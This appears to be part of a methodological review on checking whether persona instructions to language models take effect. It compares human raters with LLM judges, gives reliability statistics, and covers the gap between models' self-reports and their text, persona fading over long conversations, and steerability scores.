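| Chinese | .97 | .98 | .07 | −.07 |
| Indian culture | .95 | .90 | .20 | −.20 |
| Refusal | .96 | .78 | .21 | +.12 |
| Frustrated | .86 | .68 | .16 | +.02 |

The bias column shows that nearly all the judge's errors for Indian culture went in the same direction, since the average bias is the same size as the average gap. The correlations don't show this. The gap of .20 is almost a full step between the described points. If bias is calculated as judge minus human, as it usually is, the judge would give about .55 to a reply that people placed at .75. For frustration, the errors were almost as large but went both ways, so averaging over many replies would remove most of them.

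The paper summarises these results as 94.8 percent agreement between the people and 78.55 percent agreement between the people and the judge. Both figures are correlations written as percentages, so they don't show the share of replies on which raters agreed. Both were calculated from all 120 replies pooled together. The correlation between the judge and the people is higher, averaging .83, when calculated separately for each of the four personas. Pooling lowers it because the judge scored some personas too high and others too low.

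The paper also reports that 100 percent of scores were within 1 point of each other, but this is true of any scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

How far these results apply to cultural identity depends on what the raters looked for. The "Chinese" persona was instructed to respond only in Chinese, and raters looked for Chinese characters, Chinese words in Latin letters, dialect, and mixed Chinese and English. The correlation of .98 therefore shows that judges can recognise written Chinese, but it isn't evidence that they can recognise a Chinese writer using English.

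"Indian culture" is closer to an identity. The model had to respond as an Indian assistant would, and raters looked for Indian languages, references to customs, food or religion, and recognisable cultural stereotypes, whether positive or negative. Malik and ElSherief tested the persona on maths problems. A reply that only solved the equation would score about 0, while one that also mentioned Diwali and used a few words of Hindi could score close to 1. The raters may have agreed so well because the criteria are based on the same visible features that make a text a caricature. With only two raters, the study can't show whether Indian readers would score the replies differently from other people.

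### Twenty-five models, 151 people and three judges

A much larger comparison of people and judges assigned no personas at all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* examined how models from 17 developers behave by default. Each model answered 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. Raters scored them on five traits:

- Responsiveness: the reply adapts to the user and engages with them.
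- Deference: it stays within the request and withholds judgement.
- Guardedness: it is cautious and turns down ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: it is original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: it adds disclaimers, introductions and offers that nobody asked for.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as judges, but none rated models from its own company. The 151 human raters, recruited online, gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies. Both the models and the human raters used a five-point scale to agree or disagree with one statement per trait. The statement described either the trait or its opposite, chosen at random, which keeps raters who tend to agree with everything from skewing the averages.

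| Trait | Reliability of people's average for a text | Reliability of one judge | People and judges, single texts (ICC) | People and judges, model averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .43 | .82 | .51 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .61 | .45 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .49 | .42 | .59 |
| Boldness | .25 | .43 | .16 | .55 |
| Deference | .20 | .31 | .12 | .25 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable. The figures for people, .18 to .43, describe the average of all the ratings that a text received, about three on average. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula round gives the reliability of one person:

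single-rater reliability = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *R*)

Here *R* is the reliability of the average and *k* is the number of raters. With three raters, a reliability of .43 for the average corresponds to .20 for one rater, and .18 corresponds to .07. One person's rating of one reply was therefore mostly noise, even for guardedness, while one judge had a reliability of .82. Some of the difference may arise because people and judges didn't rate the same set of texts. The judges also received four worked examples, whereas people had two practice texts with feedback.

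The table also helps explain why people and judges disagree. For responsiveness, the average human rating has a reliability of .18, which limits its correlation with the judges' ratings to about .42 by the ceiling formula. Agreement on single texts is already at that level, so the judges matched people about as well as possible, and the remaining disagreement is among the people themselves. The ceilings for boldness (about .50) and deference (about .45) are far above the observed correlations of .16 and .12, so judges and people seem to have read the texts differently on those two traits. More human ratings would help with responsiveness, but boldness and deference probably need clearer definitions.

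As usual, averaging helps. For model averages, the mean correlation between people and judges across the five traits was .51.

### Judges, people and word count

Verbosity is the easiest of the five traits to check, because words can be counted. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, judges' average verbosity scores for the 25 models correlated .87 with average words per reply, while people's scores correlated .44. The paper concludes that the judges were scoring little more than length, although the definition of verbosity concerns unrequested material, which a long answer to a complicated question may not contain.

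The difference between .87 and .44 exaggerates the contrast between the judges and people, however. People's average verbosity scores for the models had a reliability of only .31, which limits their expected correlation with any other measure to about .56. Dividing .44 by .56 to correct for this gives roughly .79, not far below the judges' .87. People also rated only 7 to 19 replies from each model, while the word counts came from all 100.

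A second comparison within the same study is fairer, because noise in people's scores affects both of the correlations for people. Their scores correlated about as strongly with the number of disclaimers (.41) as with the number of words (.44), while judges' scores correlated less strongly with disclaimers (.48) than with words (.87). Judges therefore seem to have given length more weight relative to disclaimers than people did. This is likely but not certain, because with only 25 models the intervals are wide (.01 to .63 for people and disclaimers, for example).

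Length didn't explain the judges' scores on every trait. For responsiveness, their scores for individual replies had correlations between −.16 and .16 with length, formatting and exclamation marks. A researcher who finds that a judge gives longer replies higher scores on one trait still has to test other traits separately.

### Self-reports that are reliable but not valid

The study also asked each model 300 questions about itself, 30 times each. The answers were very consistent, and for every trait, scores from the first 15 rounds correlated at least .965 with scores from the last 15. But the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than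 average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this, because four of the five correlations are still between −.18 and .26 after correcting for it. Verbosity is the exception, since correction raises its correlation from .40 to .71. But models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words (a correlation of .12).

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' scores but only .18 with people's, so a study with no human raters might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (*p* = .04) and wouldn't be after a correction for testing five traits, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a bias. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the correlation between self-reports and the judges'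 scores. Training models to be helpful assistants may give them similar standards for a responsive answer, which would affect both their self-reports and their ratings of other models.

This matters for persona studies that use a questionnaire to check whether a model has adopted a persona. A model told to be bold may reliably describe itself as bold and still write cautious prose. This study tested default behaviour, so its figure of .09 may not apply to strong persona instructions, which could change self-reports and text together. Checking whether they do requires rating the text.

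### Two studies of the Big Five that point in opposite directions

Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, asked four models to answer questions in character, with one Big Five trait set at a level from 1 to 5. Eight annotators rated about 288 of the texts, with three annotators per text. They scored each trait from −2 (low) to +2 (high), or marked that the text gave no indication of it. A 0 therefore meant a balanced personality, whereas the midpoint of many two-ended scales can also mean a lack of evidence.

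The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. It calculated kappa only after simplifying the scores, first to whether the trait was detectable, and then to four groups (undetectable, low, middle and high). The kappas therefore don't measure whether annotators could distinguish a +1 from a +2.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* compared how two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, rated five traits from 1 to 5 in 1,080 English dialogues written by GPT-5.2. The researchers say that agreement between two judges does not replace validation by people.

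| Trait | Three people: detectable or not (kappa) | Three people: four groups (kappa) | Two judges (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .71 | .70 | .50 |
| Openness | .67 | .69 | .76 |
| Conscientiousness | .66 | .66 | .77 |
| Extraversion | .62 | .58 | .82 |
| Neuroticism | .59 | .57 | .90 |

Ranking the traits by agreement gives exactly opposite orders for people and for the judges. Agreement on agreeableness was highest among people and lowest between the judges, while neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and emotional instability) showed the opposite pattern. The texts explain this reversal better than a difference in which traits people and judges find difficult.

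In the 2025 study, nearly half of the texts written for neuroticism had no detectable sign of the trait, and most models came across as calm even when the prompt asked for high neuroticism. Annotators had to look for faint hints. With GPT-5.2, by contrast, the instruction to be neurotic explained 93 percent of the variation in neuroticism scores in dialogues without a prescribed style. The instruction to be agreeable explained only 5 percent of the variation in agreeableness scores, presumably because the model was already agreeable without it. For the other three traits, the figures were between 13 and 29 percent, and the judges' agreement was also between their agreement on neuroticism and on agreeableness.

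The low correlation for agreeableness is thus probably another effect of similar texts, which gave the judges few real differences to detect. Across the 54 conditions, the two judges' average scores for the same condition typically differed by .30 points on agreeableness, almost as little as on neuroticism (.28). On extraversion they differed by .57 points, although the judges' correlation there was .82.

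The setting of a conversation can also be mistaken for personality. When GPT-5.2 played a salesperson, a customer or someone having a casual chat, the role explained 42 percent of the variation in openness scores, compared with 25 percent for the instruction to be open. Even when the prompt mentioned no personality trait, sales and shopping dialogues scored higher for conscientiousness than casual chats. A persona study that gives its characters different jobs should therefore compare texts with and without the trait separately for each job.

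Molchanova and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge, using the same instructions as the annotators. On a scale four points wide, its average distance from the annotators' mean was .44 for openness, .54 for agreeableness, .88 for extraversion, 1.05 for conscientiousness and 1.77 for neuroticism. A judge that always answered 0, the midpoint, would never be more than 2 points off and would probably have done better on neuroticism. GPT-4o is an old model and newer judges may rate the same texts well, but these results show that a judge can be good at one trait and useless at another.

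The annotators marked the words that revealed each trait, and in 16 percent of cases those words came from the persona prompt. If a prompt describes the character as "organised" and "thorough", and the model writes that it likes to be organised and thorough, raters will agree that it is conscientious without seeing any conscientious behaviour. Forbidding the model to use the prompt's trait words, as some political studies do with labels, would prevent this.

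### Which traits raters agree on

Raters generally agree best on traits with visible signs. Chinese script and guardedness had the highest agreement in their respective studies, and frustration, humour and deference had some of the lowest. A reader can identify guardedness by pointing to the sentence in which a model declines a request. Humour is harder to agree on because it depends on the reader's taste. Deference is harder because it consists partly of what the model left out, so a rater has to imagine the opinion it might have offered. The three judges in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* had a reliability of only .31 for deference.

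The visibility of a trait only partly explains how well raters agree on it. Refusal has clear signs, and the two people who rated it for Malik and ElSherief correlated at .96, but the judge correlated with them at only .78. The criteria counted hedging and evasive answers as partial refusals, and the judge may have weighed those differently. Texts also tend to vary more on traits with clear signs, because a model either refuses or doesn't, and this variation by itself raises agreement statistics. The Big Five results suggest that variation can even reverse the order of traits by agreement.

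Even when readers can recognise a trait, as they could with guardedness, it may not have a sign that a program can count. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* counted phrases typical of refusals, which guarded models were expected to use more often. But people tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (a correlation of −.42). The count apparently picked up polite deflections, whereas the requests were designed to bring out degrees of caution.

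Researchers can get raters to agree on a social identity if they define it by its most obvious signs, such as foreign words, festivals or slang, but exaggerated text will then score higher. A definition based on outlook and experience will probably lower agreement, but it is closer to what most persona instructions call for.

None of the trait studies here tested religion, gender or dialect, and the high correlations for "Chinese" and "Indian culture" are a poor guide to how well raters would agree on those identities. Dialect may be easy to detect because it changes spelling and grammar, but judging whether it is authentic requires a rater who speaks it. A religious persona may be visible only in which reasons the writer finds convincing. For these identities, a researcher needs to run a pilot study with raters from inside and outside the group.

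## Using the ratings to check that a persona instruction worked

The simplest check on a persona instruction is to compare average scores for texts written with and without it. An instruction can pass this check and still fail in one model, at one level of intensity or halfway through a conversation. A design that catches such failures has six parts:

- No-persona control: The same model does the same task without the persona instruction.
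- Graded levels: The persona comes in at least two strengths, such as mildly and strongly conservative, and the scores should rise in that order.
- Blind raters: They see texts from all conditions in random order, without the instructions.
- Unrelated traits: Raters also score one or two properties that the instruction should leave alone, such as rudeness.
- Several wordings: Each level has two or three prompts with the same meaning, so that the result doesn't hang on one phrase.
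- Pass criterion: Before anyone scores a text, the researcher writes down what will count as success.

Rating the unrelated traits matters because a persona often changes them too. Suppose a strongly conservative prompt raises average conservatism from 0.5 to 4 out of 5 but also raises rudeness from 0.5 to 3. If readers in the main study distrust these texts, the rudeness may be the reason. Raters may also call a text rude because they dislike its politics, so it helps to have different people score the two traits. Testing a rude persona with no politics would show how rudeness alone affects readers' trust.

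Statistical significance is a poor pass criterion, because with enough texts even a tiny difference is significant. A more useful measure is how often a text from one condition outscores a text from another, counting ties as half. The researcher might require strongly conservative texts to outscore mildly conservative ones on the same topic at least 75 percent of the time, and to outscore no-persona texts at least 90 percent of the time, for every model and wording. These thresholds are judgement calls that depend on how large a difference the main study needs. With 40 topics, a result of 75 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 86 percent, so the researcher can't tell from such a small check whether the true rate is well above the threshold or slightly below it.

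If a prompt fails, the researcher can rewrite it and test the new version on fresh topics. This is better than deleting the weakest persona texts. If the model drops the persona mainly on technical topics, deleting those texts will leave the persona set with fewer technical topics than the control set.

### Seven models and three levels of ADHD

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used most of these parts. They had seven models play adults with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and also ran each model without a persona. The models described a typical workday in the first person, 50 times for each combination of level and wording.

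Each level had three wordings. One described the person in prose, with adverbs such as "sometimes" and "frequently". Another gave ratings, such as 6 out of 7 for inattention. The third paraphrased the prose and reordered the information.

Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) rated the 3,473 accounts without seeing the persona instructions. They used the observer form of a standard ADHD questionnaire, on which 12 items add up to a score from 0 to 36. The models also filled in the self-report form in character.

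| Persona | Judges' mean (standard deviation) | Self-report mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 (1.75) | 14.70 (4.45) |
| Low | 0.35 (1.88) | 1.22 (1.51) |
| Moderate | 15.60 (3.82) | 18.50 (3.99) |
| High | 20.00 (2.71) | 29.00 (2.59) |

The judges' averages are in the right order, and even the moderate persona is far above the control. The moderate and high personas are much closer to each other. Dividing the gap between them by the typical spread of the scores gives:

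standardised difference = (20.0 − 15.6) / √((3.82² + 2.71²) / 2) = 4.4 / 3.31 = 1.3

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the chance that a random "high" text outscores a random "moderate" one is:

chance = Φ(4.4 / √(3.82² + 2.71²)) = Φ(0.94) = 83 percent

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. The "moderate" text would therefore look like the stronger case of ADHD about one time in six.

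Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also report that the persona explained 89.5 percent of the variation in the judges' scores. Most of that comes from the large gap between texts with almost no symptoms and texts with many. The persona explains only about 31 percent of the variation among the moderate and high texts, based on the published means and standard deviations. Because the figure depends so much on which levels a study includes, it isn't comparable with the much lower shares for political personas in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*.

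### Failures that the averages hide

The next table breaks the judges' scores down by model. The last column comes from the same formula as the 83 percent.

| Model | No persona | Moderate | High | Chance that "high" outscores "moderate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 18.8 | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 | 16.6 | 22.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.2 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.9 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 88% |
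| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 86% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.3 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 84% |

Every model separates the two levels at least slightly better than the pooled figure suggests, because pooling adds the differences between models to the spread. But the levels aren't comparable across models. Llama's "high" persona averaged 16.5, while DeepSeek's "moderate" one averaged 18.0. A researcher who needs equally strong personas from several models has to adjust each model's prompt until the ratings match.

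Some judges also gave higher scores overall than others. GPT-5.1 gave the high persona an average of 16.2, while Claude gave the moderate persona 17.9. If the high persona had needed an average of at least 18 to pass, it would have passed with Claude or Gemini as the judge and failed with GPT-5.1. Yet all three judges scored the high persona 4.2 to 4.5 points above the moderate one, so a pass criterion based on differences between conditions is safer than one based on a fixed score.

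The choice of wording looks unimportant at first, since it explained less than 1 percent of the variation. It mattered a lot for telling moderate from high:

| Wording | Moderate | High | Chance that "high" outscores "moderate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings out of 7 | 13.4 | 20.7 | 96% |
| Paraphrase | 15.9 | 19.4 | 80% |
| Prose | 17.6 | 19.9 | 69% |

The prose wording would fail the 75 percent criterion. Its moderate and high versions list the same symptoms and differ mainly in their adverbs. A model that works every symptom into a single workday will describe much the same day whether the symptoms occur "sometimes" or "frequently". The version with ratings calls the moderate person "generally functional" and describes only minor disruption, which gives the model something different to write. The scores suggest that the three wordings weren't equivalent, although the study treats them as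 if they were.

The low persona should score below the control, and in six of the models it did. In GPT OSS, however, the low persona scored 1.99 and the control 0.27, and at least one "low" text scored 18. Scores that high occurred only with the prose wording, which describes a person without ADHD by listing the symptoms they don't have. Perhaps the model sometimes missed the negation and wrote as if the person had the symptoms. This failure is almost invisible in the overall averages, but reading the highest-scoring texts in each condition is a quick way to find such cases.

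To check the judges, five psychologists rated 20 of the workday accounts on the same form, without knowing the personas. Their average ratings agreed closely with the judges' (an ICC of .95), but the 95 percent interval runs from .57 to .99. Six of the accounts used a low-symptom persona, six a moderate one, six a high one and two none, so much of the agreement probably comes from how easy it is to tell few symptoms from many. Six moderate and six high accounts are too few to confirm the 4.4-point gap between those two levels.

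The study scored the texts only for ADHD, so it can't show whether the high persona also came across as more anxious or less competent. The prompts also list symptoms much like those on the questionnaire, so a text that acts out the whole list will score high even if it is a caricature.

### Loss of persona expression over a conversation

In a second experiment, the same models each held conversations with a model instructed to ask simple, open questions and offer no opinions. There were 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the judges rated the conversation so far, and the model in character filled in the questionnaire again.

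| Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High persona, judges' mean | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate persona, judges' mean | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No persona, judges' mean | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| High persona, self-report mean | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Agreement between judges (ICC) | .83 | .75 | .69 |

By turn 18, the high persona scored little more than the moderate persona had at turn 6. The levels also became harder to tell apart. The chance that a "high" conversation outscored a "moderate" one fell from about 82 to 71 percent, and with the prose wording it ended at 59 percent, close to chance. The self-reports did not reflect these changes.

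The decline varied by model. The high persona lost 5.5 points in GPT-5.1 and 4.8 in Llama, but only 1.6 in Claude and 1.3 in Gemini.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that models may drift back towards average behaviour, but they offer three other explanations. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the model fewer chances to express the persona. The neutral partner may have done little to prompt the behaviour. Or the judges may have rated longer texts differently, for example by averaging over more material.

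The last explanation is hard to rule out because each rating covered everything since the first turn. If the judges averaged over turns, the newest turns were weaker than the table suggests. For the average to fall from 17.5 after 6 turns to 14.0 after 18, the last 12 turns must have averaged (18 × 14.0 − 6 × 17.5) / 12 = 12.25. But a judge that gave credit for every symptom so far would have had no reason to lower its score.

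A better test would cut each conversation into three excerpts of six turns, shuffle them and have the judges rate each one separately. Asking the same question near the start and again near the end would control for the change of topic. The no-persona control is less useful here than usual, because its score is already close to 0 and can barely fall.

The judges' agreement probably dropped partly because of the decline, since the ICC falls when texts become more alike. But the gap between the judges' average ratings was also larger than on the workday accounts. Across the conversations, Claude gave the high persona an average of 19.0 and GPT-5.1 gave it 10.0. The psychologists didn't rate any conversations, so it is unclear which judge was closer to how a human would rate them.

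Studies with long conversations should therefore rate late turns as well as early ones. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues recommend reinforcing the persona during the conversation, though they didn't test a method. The obvious method to try is repeating the instruction every few turns.

### Questionnaires as a check

Instead of rating the text, many studies have the model answer a questionnaire in character, which is quick and inexpensive. In the ADHD study, this would have been misleading. Claude's self-report score fell from 17.9 without a persona to 15.7 with the moderate one, as if the instruction had reduced its symptoms, while the judges' scores for its texts rose from 2.6 to 10.0. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* also found that the self-reports of models without any persona are a poor guide to their text.

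In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 chatbot. The chatbot was either extroverted or introverted and argued either for or against a motion on the topic. As part of their check that the persona instructions had worked, they had each version answer a standard Big Five questionnaire ten times. The extroverted version scored the maximum of 5 for extroversion every time, and the introverted version averaged 1.27.

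These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had put keywords from the questionnaire's extroversion items into the prompt. A model told that it is outgoing will probably agree that it is, however it behaves in conversation. The questionnaire was more useful for checking traits the prompt was not meant to change. The extroverted version also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded, and less prone to negative emotion. Extroverts tend to differ from introverts in these ways too, so the prompt may have produced a realistic extrovert. But an effect attributed to the chatbot's extroversion could be due to its friendliness instead.

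The researchers also ran 50 conversations with a simulated user and had GPT-5 classify the transcripts. It identified the chatbot's opinion in all 50 and its personality in 47, or 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 84 to 98 percent. This is better evidence because it comes from text. But a judge that reads a whole transcript looking for introversion may notice more than a person who is debating taxes with the chatbot.

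The gap makes the study's results harder to interpret. Participants strongly preferred chatbots that shared their opinions, while the two personalities got nearly the same average ratings for competence (3.90 and 3.82 out of 5) and trust (3.42 and 3.37). People may not care how extroverted a chatbot is, or they may hardly have noticed. They did rate the extroverted chatbot as warmer (3.42 against 3.03), on a scale that included the word "sociable", so they probably noticed some difference. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure how far participants experienced the intended personality. Asking participants at the end how outgoing the chatbot seemed would have helped.

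### Identification by people

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, built eight GPT-4o chatbots that raised money for an invented wildlife charity. Each was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Before the main experiment, 193 people each chatted with one chatbot for three minutes and then picked the trait they had seen from each pair. "I am not sure" counted as a wrong answer.

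People identified the chatbot's attitude 88.6 percent of the time, its style of reasoning 73.6 percent and its authority 59.1 percent. The figure for authority conceals a complete failure in some of the chatbots:

| Share of people who identified authority correctly | Optimistic, emotional | Optimistic, rational | Pessimistic, emotional | Pessimistic, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative chatbots | 57% | 79% | 77% | 96% |
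| Submissive chatbots | 24% | 23% | 65% | 58% |

Only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. Genç and colleagues suggest that an optimistic tone sounds confident and hides submissiveness. Only 49 and 38 percent of people recognised the two pessimistic, rational chatbots as rational, perhaps because pessimism sounds emotional. A researcher who combines traits in one persona therefore has to check each combination, because readers may recognise a trait in one and miss it in another.

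Across all the chatbots, the link between intended and perceived authority was still highly significant (*p* < .001), and the researchers used all eight. In the main experiment, which had 360 different participants, authority made no significant difference to donations. This result is weak evidence that authority doesn't matter, because many participants probably couldn't tell how much authority their chatbot was meant to have. If the researchers had required every combination to meet a criterion, they would have had to rewrite the submissive prompts.

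An earlier check, in which the researchers counted types of words in 800 generated replies, had given some warning. Tone matched the intended attitude almost perfectly (a correlation of .99), but the only clear sign of submissiveness was more use of words like "I" and "me", which the prompt had asked for. The count showed that the model followed an instruction about pronouns, not that its replies would sound submissive to a reader.

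Identification also has limits, because people choose from a list that includes the right answer, and a correct choice doesn't show how strong the trait seemed. Adding a 0–5 rating for each trait would measure that strength with little extra work. It is also better to recruit separate people for the check, as Genç and colleagues did, or to ask at the end of the experiment, because asking about personality partway through draws attention to it.

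The rating question also has to be about the persona. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) placed a supportive or contrarian AI in small groups of people who weren't told about it. In a pilot, 15 people rated how human the AI teammates seemed, and the average was 5.43 out of 7. This is evidence that the disguise worked, but it doesn't show whether the AI followed its persona, because a "contrarian" that agreed with everybody could have received the same rating.

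### Steerability scores

Some researchers use a single number, called a steerability score, to summarise how well a model follows persona instructions. The term has no standard definition, and two scores from 2024 measure quite different things.

In Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, it is a share of texts. Models wrote short statements as a person with a given identity and a given opinion. GPT-4 then decided whether each statement supported that opinion or the opposite one:

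steerability score = statements that support the persona's opinion / all statements

On 1,200 statements, GPT-4's decisions agreed well with those of crowdworkers (a kappa of .81).

The study's main result is that models scored 9.7 percentage points lower for personas with unlikely combinations of traits, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending, than for personas with likely ones. For political personas, the averages were 75.9 percent for unlikely combinations and 92.5 percent for likely ones. Such combinations are common in real people. According to survey data in the paper, 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

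When the prompt gave a political opinion and no identity, the average was 91.6 percent. The models could therefore write in support of these opinions, and the conflicting label pulled them towards the stereotype. The models were Llama 2, its relatives and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still worth copying. For a conservative shop owner who supports a higher minimum wage, a researcher can test the opinion alone, the opinion with a neutral identity and the full persona.

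A high score of this kind doesn't show that the model expressed the whole persona. GPT-4 received only the two opinions, so a statement by the liberal hawk would count as a success even if it sounded like a conservative wrote it. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 100 percent for likely political personas, so its score there can't show that a new prompt is better. Its statements for each persona were also much more alike than those of the other models.

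Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions. Models were easier to steer towards the opinion they had picked only 51.5 percent of the time.

The other score, from Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measures how far a prompt moves a model from its usual behaviour. The prompt lists one or more principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and the model answers yes or no when asked whether it would say various other statements. The index for steering towards a trait is:

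index = (distance from baseline to maximum − distance from steered to maximum) / distance from minimum to maximum

The maximum is the result if every answer expressed the trait, and the minimum if every answer expressed its opposite. In practice, the index is the change in the average as a share of the range.

The index should measure change from the baseline, because a model that is already agreeable would give agreeable answers without the prompt. But dividing that change by the whole range understates the effect of a prompt that pushes a model towards the end it already starts near. If the baseline is .9 and the prompt raises the score to 1, the index is only .1, even though the model has moved as far as it can. This helps to explain why the six models in the study were usually easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. For Llama 3 8B, a single principle moved the average by .22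 towards a trait and by .56 away from it.

The same calculation works with ratings of text. In the ADHD study, the high persona raised the judges' average from 2.19 to 20.0, a change of 49 percent of the 36-point scale. The low persona lowered it from 2.19 to 0.35, which is 5 percent of the scale but 84 percent of the distance to 0. Reporting both percentages shows whether a change was small because the model followed the instruction weakly or because the average was already near the end of the scale.

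Miehling and colleagues also varied the number of principles in the prompt. More principles generally moved the models further, but the more advanced models levelled off early and some models occasionally moved back. A researcher can plot the same curve for a persona description by adding one sentence at a time and rating the text at each length. Miehling and colleagues used yes-or-no answers because a judge rating free text would add its own biases, but they say these answers may only approximate what a model does in free text. Designers of a benchmark covering dozens of traits have to choose between these two problems, but a researcher studying one persona can rate the text and test the judge.

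### Diagnosing a failed check

Most failures have more than one possible cause, and the average score alone won't identify it.

| Result | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Persona texts score no higher than the control | The model ignored the instruction, the control already expresses the persona, or the task gives it no chance to show | Read ten texts from each condition, then try a task that calls for the trait |
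| Persona beats the control, but neighbouring levels overlap | The prompts differ only in adverbs, or scores bunch near the top of the scale | Have people compare pairs from the two levels, then rewrite the levels with different content |
| One model or wording fails and the others pass | The model misread a phrase, such as a list of symptoms that the person lacks | Read the most extreme texts and test a new wording on fresh topics |
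| The questionnaire changes and the text doesn't | The model repeats the prompt's description of the persona | Remove the questionnaire's words from the prompt and rely on ratings of text |
| Judges see a difference and people don't | The judge rewards labels or words from the prompt, or people had too little text | Replace those words with neutral ones in a sample, and give people longer texts |
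| An unrelated trait moves too | The persona description includes it, or raters let one impression colour the other | Use separate raters for each trait and add a persona with only the unrelated trait |
| Readers recognise a trait in some combinations only | Another trait hides it | Test the trait alone, then add the others one at a time |
| Scores fall during a conversation | The persona fades, the topic changes, or the judge reacts to length | Rate separate excerpts of equal length and repeat an early question near the end |
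| Scores are near the maximum and the texts resemble one another | The model is writing a caricature | Compare the texts with writing by real people of that kind |
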